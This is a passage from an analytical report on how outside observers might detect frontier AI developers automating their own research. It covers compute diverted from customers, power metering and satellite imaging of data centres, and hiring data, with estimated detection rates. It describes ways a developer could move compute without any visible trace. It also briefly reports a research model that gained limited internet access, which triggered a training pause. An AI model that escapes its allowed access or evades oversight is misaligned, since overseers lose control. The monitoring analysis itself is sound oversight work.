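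The prospectus also gives an idea of how much revenue Anthropic would lose by diverting compute from customers. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 against a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If less than a third of that expense served customers, each dollar of serving compute brought in more than five dollars of revenue. A company in that position would do better to rent more chips than to take them from customers, as long as there are chips to rent. But that figure is an average. Free users bring in little or nothing, and a company short of chips would probably cut their computing capacity first.

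Outsiders also cannot work out the research share by subtracting what customers seem to use from a company's total, because estimates of the total are too uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That interval extends more than 25% either side of the median, while halving the capacity that serves customers in the worked case shifts only 15% of the total.

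### What customers would notice

A company can free chips from serving customers by limiting use or raising prices. It can also run more requests on each chip at once, which raises total output but makes each user wait longer. Retiring an old model or closing a product frees the chips that ran it. If the company leaves too few chips for customers, requests fail at busy times.

| Trace | Who records it, and how often | Common causes other than diversion |
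| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage limits | The company's help pages, at each change; users and web archives keep old versions | More customers, a few very heavy users, new subscription plans |
| Prices | Public price lists, at each change | Competition, the running cost of a new model |
| Response speed | Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, several times a day | Busy hours, larger models, new hardware |
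| Outages | Company status pages and sites that collect users' complaints, continuously | Software faults, sudden demand |
| Retired models | Company notices, often months ahead | Routine replacement |
| Closed products | Company announcements, rarely | Weak sales, a change of strategy |
| Traffic on routing services | OpenRouter, weekly | Rivals' prices and new releases |

Response speed has the best data in this list, because testers send the same requests every day and keep the results. It is easy to misread, though, since a company can slow one model down while running another on its faster chips. Usage limits matter more to customers, but companies often describe them only as a multiple of another plan's allowance, so a cut can be hard to measure.

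Some of the chips that run a developer's models for customers may be unavailable for its research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. The developer may lack operational control over the chips behind those services, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that cloud-hosted services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, about a quarter of what went to customers. That share has probably grown, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' marketplaces, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. If the developer in the worked case couldn't reassign half its serving compute, ending all direct service would give research 23% more compute instead of 46%.

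Observers can also compare a model's speed on the company's own service with its speed on Amazon's or Google's. If the company moved its own chips to research, the model should slow down on the company's service but not on the other two. A surge in demand for the model would tend to slow all three. A fault in the company's own systems could also slow only the company's service, though not usually for weeks.

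A developer can quickly change what runs on the chips it does control. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that decides which workloads run on which chips across its cloud suppliers. With a system like that, a developer could move computing capacity from customers to experiments without signing a new contract or involving anyone outside the company. The suppliers might see some sign of the change, since Anthropic warns investors that suppliers may gain insight into its computing requirements. But the suppliers are also Anthropic's investors and competitors, and they have little reason to publish what they see.

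### Telling a diversion from a surge in demand

Tighter limits and slower responses may mean that a developer has moved computing capacity to experiments, but they also occur when demand surges, and AI products have been very popular. To tell these causes apart, an observer has to look at how much the company is serving, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Tokens and revenue rise in a surge, but fall or at least stop growing when the company diverts capacity.

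| | Demand surge | Chips taken from customers | New chips withheld from customers | Chips freed by cheaper inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits and speed | Worse | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| Tokens served | Up | Down | Flat | Unchanged |
| Revenue at constant prices | Up | Down | Flat | Unchanged |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Down | Up | Up | Unchanged |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that second quarter, revenue grew by 1,368% and compute costs by 300%. Customer demand growing faster than computing capacity could therefore explain any tightening of Anthropic's usage limits in those months.

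The next quarter is less clear, and an observer watching only the ratio of revenue to compute expense would have raised a false alarm. The ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. The compute cost of a dollar of revenue therefore rose back to 58 cents, as it would if computing had moved from customers to experiments. But revenue still grew by about 47% in the quarter, and Anthropic blames the ratio's decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them the ratio would have been about 1.78, so they explain roughly a sixth of the fall.

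A diversion of chips may also not show up in revenue. If a company frees chips by raising prices, it serves fewer tokens but earns more on each, so its revenue may hardly change. Token counts are a better test, but they are much harder to get. OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, publishes weekly counts by model, but only for its own traffic. In the week ending August 18, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth. Sacra mentions that ranking in connection with OpenAI's aggressive price cuts, and repeats OpenRouter's caution that token volume doesn't directly equal requests, users or spending. A model can fall in the ranking because a rival became cheaper, even if the number of chips used to serve it hasn't changed.

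If one company's token usage fell sharply across several of its models while it tightened its usage limits, the fall would be harder to attribute to customers leaving for a cheaper rival. Their departure would free up capacity, so the company should be loosening its limits.

### Cheaper inference frees chips without a trace

A developer can also move chips from customers to experiments without making the service worse if each request needs less computing than before. The industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much serving work as a year earlier.

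In the worked case, a company with that gain could serve the same customers at the same speed with 17 parts instead of 30. The 13 freed parts would raise research compute by 20%, almost as much as halving the service would. Some of Li's gain may come from newer chips that suit inference better, which a company with fixed hardware wouldn't get. Software gains alone would free fewer parts, but customers still wouldn't see any change.

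Customer demand normally absorbs such gains. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have been using far more AI each year, and price cuts pass some of the savings on to them and encourage more use. But a company decides how much to pass on. If it kept prices and usage limits the same and used the freed computing capacity for its research agents, outsiders could detect the change only from what the agents produced or from an account of how the company used its chips.

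Automated research would make this easier, because reducing the computing capacity that inference needs is well-specified engineering work of the kind AI does best. The better the automation worked, the less capacity a company would need to take openly from its customers.

### The closure of Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, including the app, website and developer interface. This was a clear example of a company withdrawing computing from customers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computing on fewer things. All the leading AI companies were short of processing power for both research and products at the time.

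There were at least three other explanations. One is that the product was failing. After its launch in September 2025, the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. The second is that OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google and was putting capital, chips and products for businesses ahead of experimental bets. In that case, Sora's chips may have moved to other customers, with no change in the total used for serving. The third is that OpenAI had just completed initial development of its next major family of models, code-named Spud, which would need chips for further training and then for its launch.

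These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI has not said where the chips went. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through because of the closure. To give up a deal of that size, OpenAI must have wanted the resources for something else. That is evidence of a shortage, but OpenAI could have needed the chips for business customers just as easily as for research.

OpenAI's later disclosures make it less likely that the closure was a sign of automated research. The agents' total running time did not exceed human working time until June, so in March they probably used too few chips to force OpenAI to close a product. The chips could still have gone to experiments designed by people, which would have looked the same from outside. OpenAI also kept Sora's research team, which moved on to simulating the physical world for robotics.

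An observer could therefore have recorded the closure within a day but learned almost nothing about automation from it, because the closure was probably about as likely whether or not the developer was automating its research (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### The chips OpenAI moved in August 2026

The best-measured reassignment of chips by any leading developer followed OpenAI's safety restriction on its Astra models. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra's use of chips fell by 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Astra must therefore have held about a quarter of the chips beforehand. Roughly 15% of all the chips in those workloads left Astra during the week, including about 13% that went straight to other models. If OpenAI still divided its computing evenly between research and customers, and if these workloads made up most of its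 research, a cut of up to 15% in customer service would have freed the same number of chips. A cut that large would probably have set off complaints within hours.

This move set off none, because the chips went from one research project to another. The public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish it. A developer that reassigned the same chips from human-led experiments to AI-led ones would leave as little trace, and it would have less reason to mention the change because it would have no safety measure to explain. The episode also shows how fast a large developer can find other uses for its chips. A company that intended to hand its research to agents could probably make the change in a week or two, without leaving hardware idle long enough for an outsider to notice.

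### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

The usefulness of this sign depends on how strictly an observer defines it. Under a loose definition, the sign is any noticeable cut in service to customers within six months, such as tighter limits, slower responses or a closed product. Such cuts are common whether or not a company is automating its research. Under a strict definition, the cut must last a full quarter while the number of tokens served stays flat or falls.

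The rates in the table are guesses, and the last two columns apply them to an observer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the company has automated its research.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| Strict | 15% | 5% | 3 | 25% | 9% |

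The strict version of this sign has a low detection rate because a company has better ways to get chips for experiments. It can reassign chips already used for research, use chips freed by more efficient inference, or rent more. Events in 2026 fit this. During the summer, OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff, and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by Anthropic's own measure. Yet both companies cut prices, and Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in three months. Neither company had fully automated its research, so these cases aren't outright misses. But a great deal of automation took place without the sign, so its absence shouldn't reassure anyone.

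Full automation might change the incentives. If a company believed that a few months of faster research would decide its future, it might give up five dollars of revenue to free a dollar's worth of computing for experiments. That possibility is the main reason to put the detection rate at 15% and not lower.

The strict version should raise few false alarms, because a company that is losing traffic normally has chips to spare. The exception is a company that loses some of its computing supply. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from SpaceX under an agreement that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and Fried reports that the payments are expected to reach $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX canceled, Anthropic might have to ration its customers and serve fewer tokens without having moved any computing to experiments. An observer would probably hear about a cancellation that large.

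The lag varies with the kind of evidence. Testers can see a slowdown within a day, and OpenRouter's counts take about a week. Revenue figures take longer. Anthropic's for the quarter ending September 30 came out on November 2. Figures on how a company divides its computing take longest. Epoch AI published its 2025 estimate for OpenAI in September 2026, and Anthropic's split for January to June became public on October 26. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators based at the company monitor how it allocates computing, which could shorten the delay if they publish what they find.

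If Anthropic had moved many chips from customers to agents at the start of January, outsiders could first have seen the change in the company's own accounts when the prospectus came out almost 300 days later. In Forethought's slow case, with *r* at 0.7, software efficiency could double five times in that period, reaching about 32 times its starting level.

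## Power use and satellite observation of data centres

Chips that a developer moves from customers to experiments usually stay in the same racks and draw electricity through the same substation. Optical satellite images show a site's buildings, cooling plant and generators, which indicate how much power it could use. Thermal images show heat, which gives a rough idea of which parts are running. Electricity meters measure how much power the site actually uses over time, but normally only the operator, its landlord and the power companies see the readings.

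### What changes a site's power use

A simple formula gives the power a site draws:

site power = overhead factor × number of chips × (idle power + utilisation × (full power − idle power))

The overhead factor covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Utilisation is how heavily the chips are used, from 0 to 100%. Idle and full power are given per chip and include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server.

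Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 0.4 kW when idle and 1.4 kW at full load, with an overhead factor of 1.2. At 70% utilisation, each chip draws 1.1 kW and the site draws 132 MW, rising to 1.2 kW and 144 MW at 80%. The idle figure is an assumption, but the others are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H100 draws about 1.45 kW, including its share of other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes an overhead factor at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

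The formula gives the same power whatever the chips are used for. If the operator replaces customers' requests with experiments at the same utilisation, the site still draws 132 MW. Automating research would change the site's power only if it also changed utilisation, for example because AI agents kept experiments running through the night.

Chips may draw different amounts of power for different kinds of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which training left about 3% of headroom below the chips' maximum power rating and serving requests left about 21%. If average power differed by as much, moving 15,000 of the site's chips from customers to training would add about 4.5 MW. Moving them to research agents would add less or nothing, because an agent runs a model in much the same way as a customer's request does.

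Weather can have a larger effect than either change. Cooling takes more power on hot days. At 70% utilisation, a rise in the overhead factor from 1.1 to 1.2 adds 11 MW to the site's power use, nearly as much as a ten-percentage-point rise in utilisation.

### Estimating capacity from optical images

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite images. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by looking for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation.

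The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the site can use, because almost all of that power has to be removed as heat. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. They multiply capacity by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power. They multiply IT power by the overhead factor to get the power of the whole site.

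*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses cooling equipment to estimate IT power at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably didn't house powerful AI chips and left it out of the estimate. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

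That figure is the buildings' capacity, and they use less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the district, which lowers the total for the four buildings to about 216 MW. Excluding one building that had not started operating leaves 170 MW. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales about four months before each building opened to estimate that the three working buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, Horinger is close to the illustrative site in size.

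Some images also show whether a building is running. At Horinger, analysts saw water vapour above cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans, which indicate that the blades were turning. These signs distinguish a working building from an unfinished one, but they are little help in telling 70% chip utilisation from 80%.

Epoch AI has tested its cooling method against other evidence. At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Where other reference figures were available, the method's results were 77% to 118% of them, although Epoch AI had used the same figures to tune the method. Further analysis suggested that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For the illustrative site, which would draw 168 MW at full load, that means a range of about 120 to 235 MW. The method can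 also fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment, as when they got 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building after mistaking its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Better estimates of capacity would not reveal a rise in power use from 132 to 144 MW, because the site needs no new equipment to draw the extra power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that optical images are better for tracking construction than for tracking ongoing activity, since a finished site changes little. Optical images work well for detecting undisclosed construction. In April 2025, for example, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although permits covered only 15.

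An image also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, from a competitor. A data centre can therefore pass from one leading developer to another without a new building or cooling unit.

### Measuring activity from heat

Thermal images come closer to showing actual power use. According to *High resolution thermal data from space*, by the London company SatVu, the American Landsat satellites have a thermal resolution of around 100 metres, so a large building covers only a few pixels. SatVu sells images at 3.5 metres, sharp enough to show individual substations and banks of cooling equipment.

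In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, which uses 700 MW according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image showed which parts of the site were active, but SatVu gave no estimate of power use. A 12 MW change would be less than 2% of the site's load.

SatVu described the image as showing activity in near real time. But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera had since failed. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so the image was about two years old when the public saw it. SatVu had no satellite in orbit at the time.

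Its successor, HotSat-2, was working by May 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that its first images included an Indian refinery running at reduced capacity. This is closer to what an observer of data centres needs than an image showing only whether a site is on or off. For the illustrative site, though, the observer would have to detect a 9% rise in heat and separate it from the effects of weather. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises early detection of when a site starts operating, which is a much larger change, but gives no error rate even for that.

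The table compares the satellite images. The prices of optical images come from the Federation of American Scientists, and the planned frequency of thermal images comes from eoPortal's *satellite vu*.

| | Free optical (Sentinel-2) | Commercial optical | Commercial thermal (SatVu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | 10 m | 30 to 50 cm for this work | 3.5 m |
| What it shows | Cleared land, new buildings | Cooling units, generators, sometimes moving fans | Which parts give off heat |
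| Time between images | Short, with no need to order | 26 to 267 days between dated observations of Horinger since June 2025 | A few hours, once all seven planned satellites are in orbit |
| Price | Free | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre | None in SatVu's announcements |
| Published error | None for power | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of power estimates | None in SatVu's announcements |

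### What rapid swings in power can show

A meter can record the pattern of a site's power use as well as its level. During a large training run, tens of thousands of chips calculate in step, pause to exchange results, and start again, and their power use falls at each pause. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large training clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. The swings can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations of about one cycle a second. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start at different times, so its load changes over minutes or hours.

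Researchers have tried to use these patterns to identify the work being done, at three distances from the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the supply to a whole site (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues used the readings that grid operators already collect from substations (*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, 2026).

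| Study | Access needed | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Inside the server, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings from one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, serving and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site's power supply, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | Detects at least 96% of large training runs, with 1% false alarms |
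| Chaudhary and colleagues | Grid operator's data, 1 reading a second | Simulated grid with three AI data centres | Separates synchronised from independent loads well above chance |

Gargiulo and Kulp's method works mainly because each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters, which serving customers never requires. The update draws less power than the rest of the step and has a recognisable pattern. Accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256, but that is still about 39,000 readings a second, and the probe that takes them must be installed inside the operator's building. They tested only a single chip running models of up to 21 billion parameters.

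Kimpson and colleagues' method needs much less access. It detects the regular cycle in a training run's power use, which repeats about once a second, and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. Simpler tests for a fixed rhythm work badly because real training runs drift. In simulations, one such test detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift, while the new method detected all of the drifting runs. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and averaging over a full second hides the cycle. A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, so an observer would have to combine many windows.

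Chaudhary and colleagues use readings that are too slow to follow a one-second cycle, so they test whether the loads at several substations rise and fall together, as they would if one training run were spread over several sites. They assume synchronised episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, much longer than the cycle Kimpson and colleagues simulate. Measurements from a real multi-site training run would show which assumption is more accurate, but neither team had them.

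None of these methods would distinguish automated research from the work it replaces. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site runs eight small training and fine-tuning jobs whether or not it also runs a large one, and the detector has to ignore them. Automated research would run many such small experiments, and the agents' own power use would look like that of serving customers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the computation that could be hidden in a power reading. That would help to enforce a cap on computing, but a software-only loop can run within any cap that the developer's existing work already meets.

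A fast meter could still help by recording when each large training run starts and ends. Forethought suggests that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs, so in an accelerating loop, a site's training runs might shrink from months to weeks. That would be evidence about the speed of progress, which the other signs in this section don't provide. But a developer may also shorten its runs because it has bought more chips or is training smaller models.

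Operators also have a reason to remove these power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths them out by drawing extra power. On a region-scale training cluster, the software removed the training pulses completely. As this kind of smoothing spreads, fewer training runs will be detectable with a power meter outside the building, even at companies that aren't trying to hide them.

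### Whether a flatter daily cycle would be visible

People mostly use AI products while they are awake, so the power used to serve them should rise during the day and fall at night, although customers in different time zones partly even it out. Experiments can run at any hour, so if a developer gives more of its chips to experiments, its power use should vary less over the day.

Suppose 30,000 of the illustrative site's 100,000 chips serve customers, with utilisation ranging from 50% at night to 90% at the busiest hour, while the other chips stay at 70%. The site's load then varies between about 125 and 139 MW, a daily swing of 14.4 MW. If the developer moves half of the customer-serving chips to experiments with steady utilisation and the rest keep the same pattern, the swing falls to 7.2 MW, a change that an hourly meter would easily record.

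The developer could also leave customers' service as it is and run research agents on the chips that customers leave idle at night. The site would then draw about 139 MW around the clock, and its average load would rise by 5%. Customers wouldn't see tighter limits or slower responses, but a meter could record the change, so power data would probably be most useful in this case.

However, a flatter daily cycle has other plausible causes. The company might generate training data at night, or attract customers in other time zones. Customers' AI agents may also keep working overnight. As more people use agents for long tasks, daily cycles should flatten across the industry, including at companies that do little research.

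At a shared cloud site, the change would be much harder to see. Suppose the developer rents a quarter of a campus with 400,000 chips, and other tenants use 150,000 chips to serve customers with the same daily pattern. Those tenants add 72 MW to the daily swing, so if their customers' habits changed that amount by 10%, the effect would be as large as the 7.2 MW change the observer is looking for. Cooling needs also vary over the day, and an overhead factor 0.02 higher in the afternoon than at night would add almost 9 MW to the afternoon load. An observer with only the campus's total load could not pick out the developer's change, but the cloud company could if it measured each tenant separately.

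OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was spread over sites belonging to several companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. But some sites have one main user. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which had more than 600 MW of IT power in late 2025, over 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. If so, a meter there would measure mostly Anthropic's power use. However, Anthropic could move customers' requests to Indiana and experiments elsewhere. The campus's daily cycle in power use would then become more pronounced, even if the company as a whole was doing more research.

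### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is a good test of what outsiders can detect, because its dates are known and stopping work should change power use much more than having AI direct the work instead of people.

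The effect on power use depends on what happened to the chips. If they went idle, the load at a site like the illustrative one, devoted entirely to the paused work, would have fallen from 132 to 48 MW. The fall across all of OpenAI's sites would have been much smaller, about 8% using the illustrative figures for power per chip. This assumes that the paused models used a quarter of all research chips, about Astra's share of training workloads in August, and that research used half the company's total, so that one chip in eight went idle.

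But if other projects had taken up 85% of the lost use, as they did in August, the fall would have been little more than 1%, which a change in the weather could easily cause. If a site's records show a deep fall that lasted eleven days, the chips sat idle. A brief dip, or none, would suggest that OpenAI quickly found other work for them. In that case, even a halt to a company's most important training could be hard to see in its power use. The utilities and cloud companies that supply OpenAI are best placed to check, because they can compare individual sites before, during and after the pause.

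Satellites would probably have missed an eleven-day pause at the Horinger site. Epoch AI's dated observations of the site between March and August 2026 were about 55 days apart on average, so there was about a one-in-five chance that one would fall within the pause. Even then, the image might not have revealed the pause, because an idle site of this kind would still draw over a third of its usual power, so some of its fans would keep turning.

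### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

In satellite images, the sign would be a visible rise in activity at an existing site within six months. In meter readings, it would be a daily cycle that stays flatter for a full quarter, with a higher average load and no new chips. New chips could raise the load in the same way, so an observer needs another source for the chip count, such as delivery records or the operator. The rates below are guesses, again for an observer who starts at 10%.

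| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Meter at a site with one main user | 30% | 15% | 2 | 18% | 8% |
| Meter at a shared cloud site | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 12% | 10% |

The satellite row has a ratio of 1 because a developer can switch its chips to different work without new construction, and sites become busier for many ordinary reasons. The detection rate for a site with one main user is only 30% because a developer that already keeps its chips busy at night has little spare capacity to fill. The false-alarm rate for such a site could rise well above 15% as customers' agents run more at night.

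Even clear optical evidence arrives late. The image showing Horinger's third AI building in operation was taken on August 18, 2026, and Epoch AI's update giving the site's capacity came 80 days later. The building could have started operating at any time in the weeks before the image. A power meter records a change immediately, but an observer would need about three months of readings to rule out a holiday, a heatwave or a single large project. The observer would also depend on the meter's owner to share the readings. A cloud company with separate readings for each tenant could recognise a flatter cycle in power use within weeks, since it would also know whether it had installed more chips.

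## Hiring, headcount and the mix of jobs

Handing research to AI should eventually change whom a developer employs, and hiring leaves more public records than chip or power use. Companies advertise jobs, employees list their jobs on LinkedIn, and publicly traded companies report their headcount. But automation could reduce hiring, increase it, or only change the kinds of people a company wants, so an observer has to know which change to look for.

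### What automation could do to jobs

In their workshop report, Toner and colleagues describe several models of how automation might proceed. The models have fairly clear implications for jobs, though the report doesn't include a hiring forecast for each one.

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI does a growing share of the research and raises productivity, by perhaps 20% at first and eventually tenfold or more. AI has advanced furthest in engineering, so a company would probably stop hiring junior research engineers first. In the "explosion" version, the gains compound until the company hardly needs human researchers. In the "fizzle" version, automation also spreads, but it produces too little progress to sustain itself, and capabilities level off. Hiring data would look the same in both versions for some time.

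The Amdahl's law model is named after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a system helps less and less once another part holds the system back. AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to devise new research programmes. Each person who can do that would become more valuable, so hiring may rise.

In the expanding-pie model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do. An engineer who used to write experiments might instead check the ones that agents write. This changes the mix of jobs but doesn't necessarily change the total number.

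| Model | Junior research engineers | Research scientists | Total research staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity multiplier | Fewer, early | Fewer, later | Falls |
| Amdahl's law | Fewer | More | Could rise or fall |
| Expanding pie | Move to new tasks | Move to new tasks | Steady or rising |

Toner and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off entry-level research engineers and hires research scientists instead. The company probably expects to automate the engineers' work soon, but not the scientists'. This change in staffing would be evidence of partial automation. If AI ran whole research cycles by itself, the company would need fewer scientists too.

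### Where the numbers come from

| Source | What it shows | Main errors | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a company wants now | Old adverts, several hires from one advert | Days |
| Professional profiles | Who works there, with job titles | Late updates, vague titles | Weeks to months |
| Company filings | Total headcount on a stated date | Little detail on research staff | Weeks to more than a year |
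| Press reports | Hiring plans, freezes and rounded totals | Missing dates, copied figures | Varies |

Job advertisements give the earliest information. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a small site that checks company job boards daily, listed 749 open positions at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. It also counted 55 as "filled or pulled", which combines jobs that were filled with plans that were cancelled. An observer looking for a hiring freeze needs to separate the two. The history is also short, because companies delete old adverts and FirstIn's record begins when the site started tracking OpenAI.

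Staff profiles are better for job types, but many researchers and engineers at AI companies share the title "member of technical staff", so an observer can't tell them apart by title. Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers team by team and leaving out people who build products on top of existing models. A company's personnel department could do that easily, but an outsider working from profiles would have to guess where many people belong.

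Even a simple headcount total can mislead if it has no date. Anthropic's headcount probably more than doubled during 2025, so a figure for that year doesn't help much in measuring a trend unless the observer knows which month it is from.

### Headcount during the acceleration

Anthropic is the best test case, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up since October 2025. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount grew by an average of about 28% a quarter over that period.

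To see whether hiring slowed, an observer needs the headcount from around October 2025, which can be roughly estimated from other numbers in the filing. Revenue per employee was $1.4 million for the 12 months ending September 30, 2025. Nine-month revenue figures in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) imply that Anthropic took in about $2.6 billion between January and September 2025. The last quarter of 2024 probably added less than $0.6 billion, since revenue was growing and the first half of 2025 brought in only $1.163 billion. Dividing the 12-month total by $1.4 million gives roughly 1,800 to 2,300 employees.

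If the middle estimate of 2,000 employees is right, Anthropic's headcount grew by between 8% and 9% a month both before and after October 2025. The high estimate implies that growth slowed from about 10% a month to 7%, and the low estimate implies that it rose from about 7% to 9%. Headcount therefore grew at much the same percentage rate while Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. In absolute numbers, net hiring rose from roughly 120 people a month to 275.

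Headcount growth in the summer of 2026 is harder to judge. *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, an undated ontargetish article, put Anthropic's headcount at about 5,000. If that was the figure in June, headcount grew by only 6% by the end of September, which would look like a sharp slowdown. But 5,000 is a round number from a weak source, and a June headcount of 4,500 would make the growth 18%.

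Staff costs don't show clearly whether headcount grew. They were $1.7 billion in the third quarter, about 8% above the quarterly average for the first half. However, DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying Business Insider, reports that $1.1 billion of this was stock-based pay. Stock-based pay depends on the value and timing of share awards as well as on the number of employees.

The headcount of 5,300 includes sales, legal and other staff as well as researchers. If Anthropic had 600 researchers in September 2025 and hired no more, the rest of the company would have had to grow from about 1,400 people to 4,700 to reach that total. That seems unlikely, but the total alone doesn't rule it out.

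Less information is available on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had 749 open positions in August, when its agents were logging about three times as many hours as its staff, so a general hiring freeze seems unlikely. Hiring may still have slowed, but there is no earlier count to compare with. Alphabet reports one headcount for the whole group, so its filings don't show how many people Google DeepMind employs or whether its hiring has changed.

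A company can also hire rapidly while planning to automate its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company's workforce more than doubled in a year while it was pursuing that plan.

### Why a hiring freeze takes so long to show

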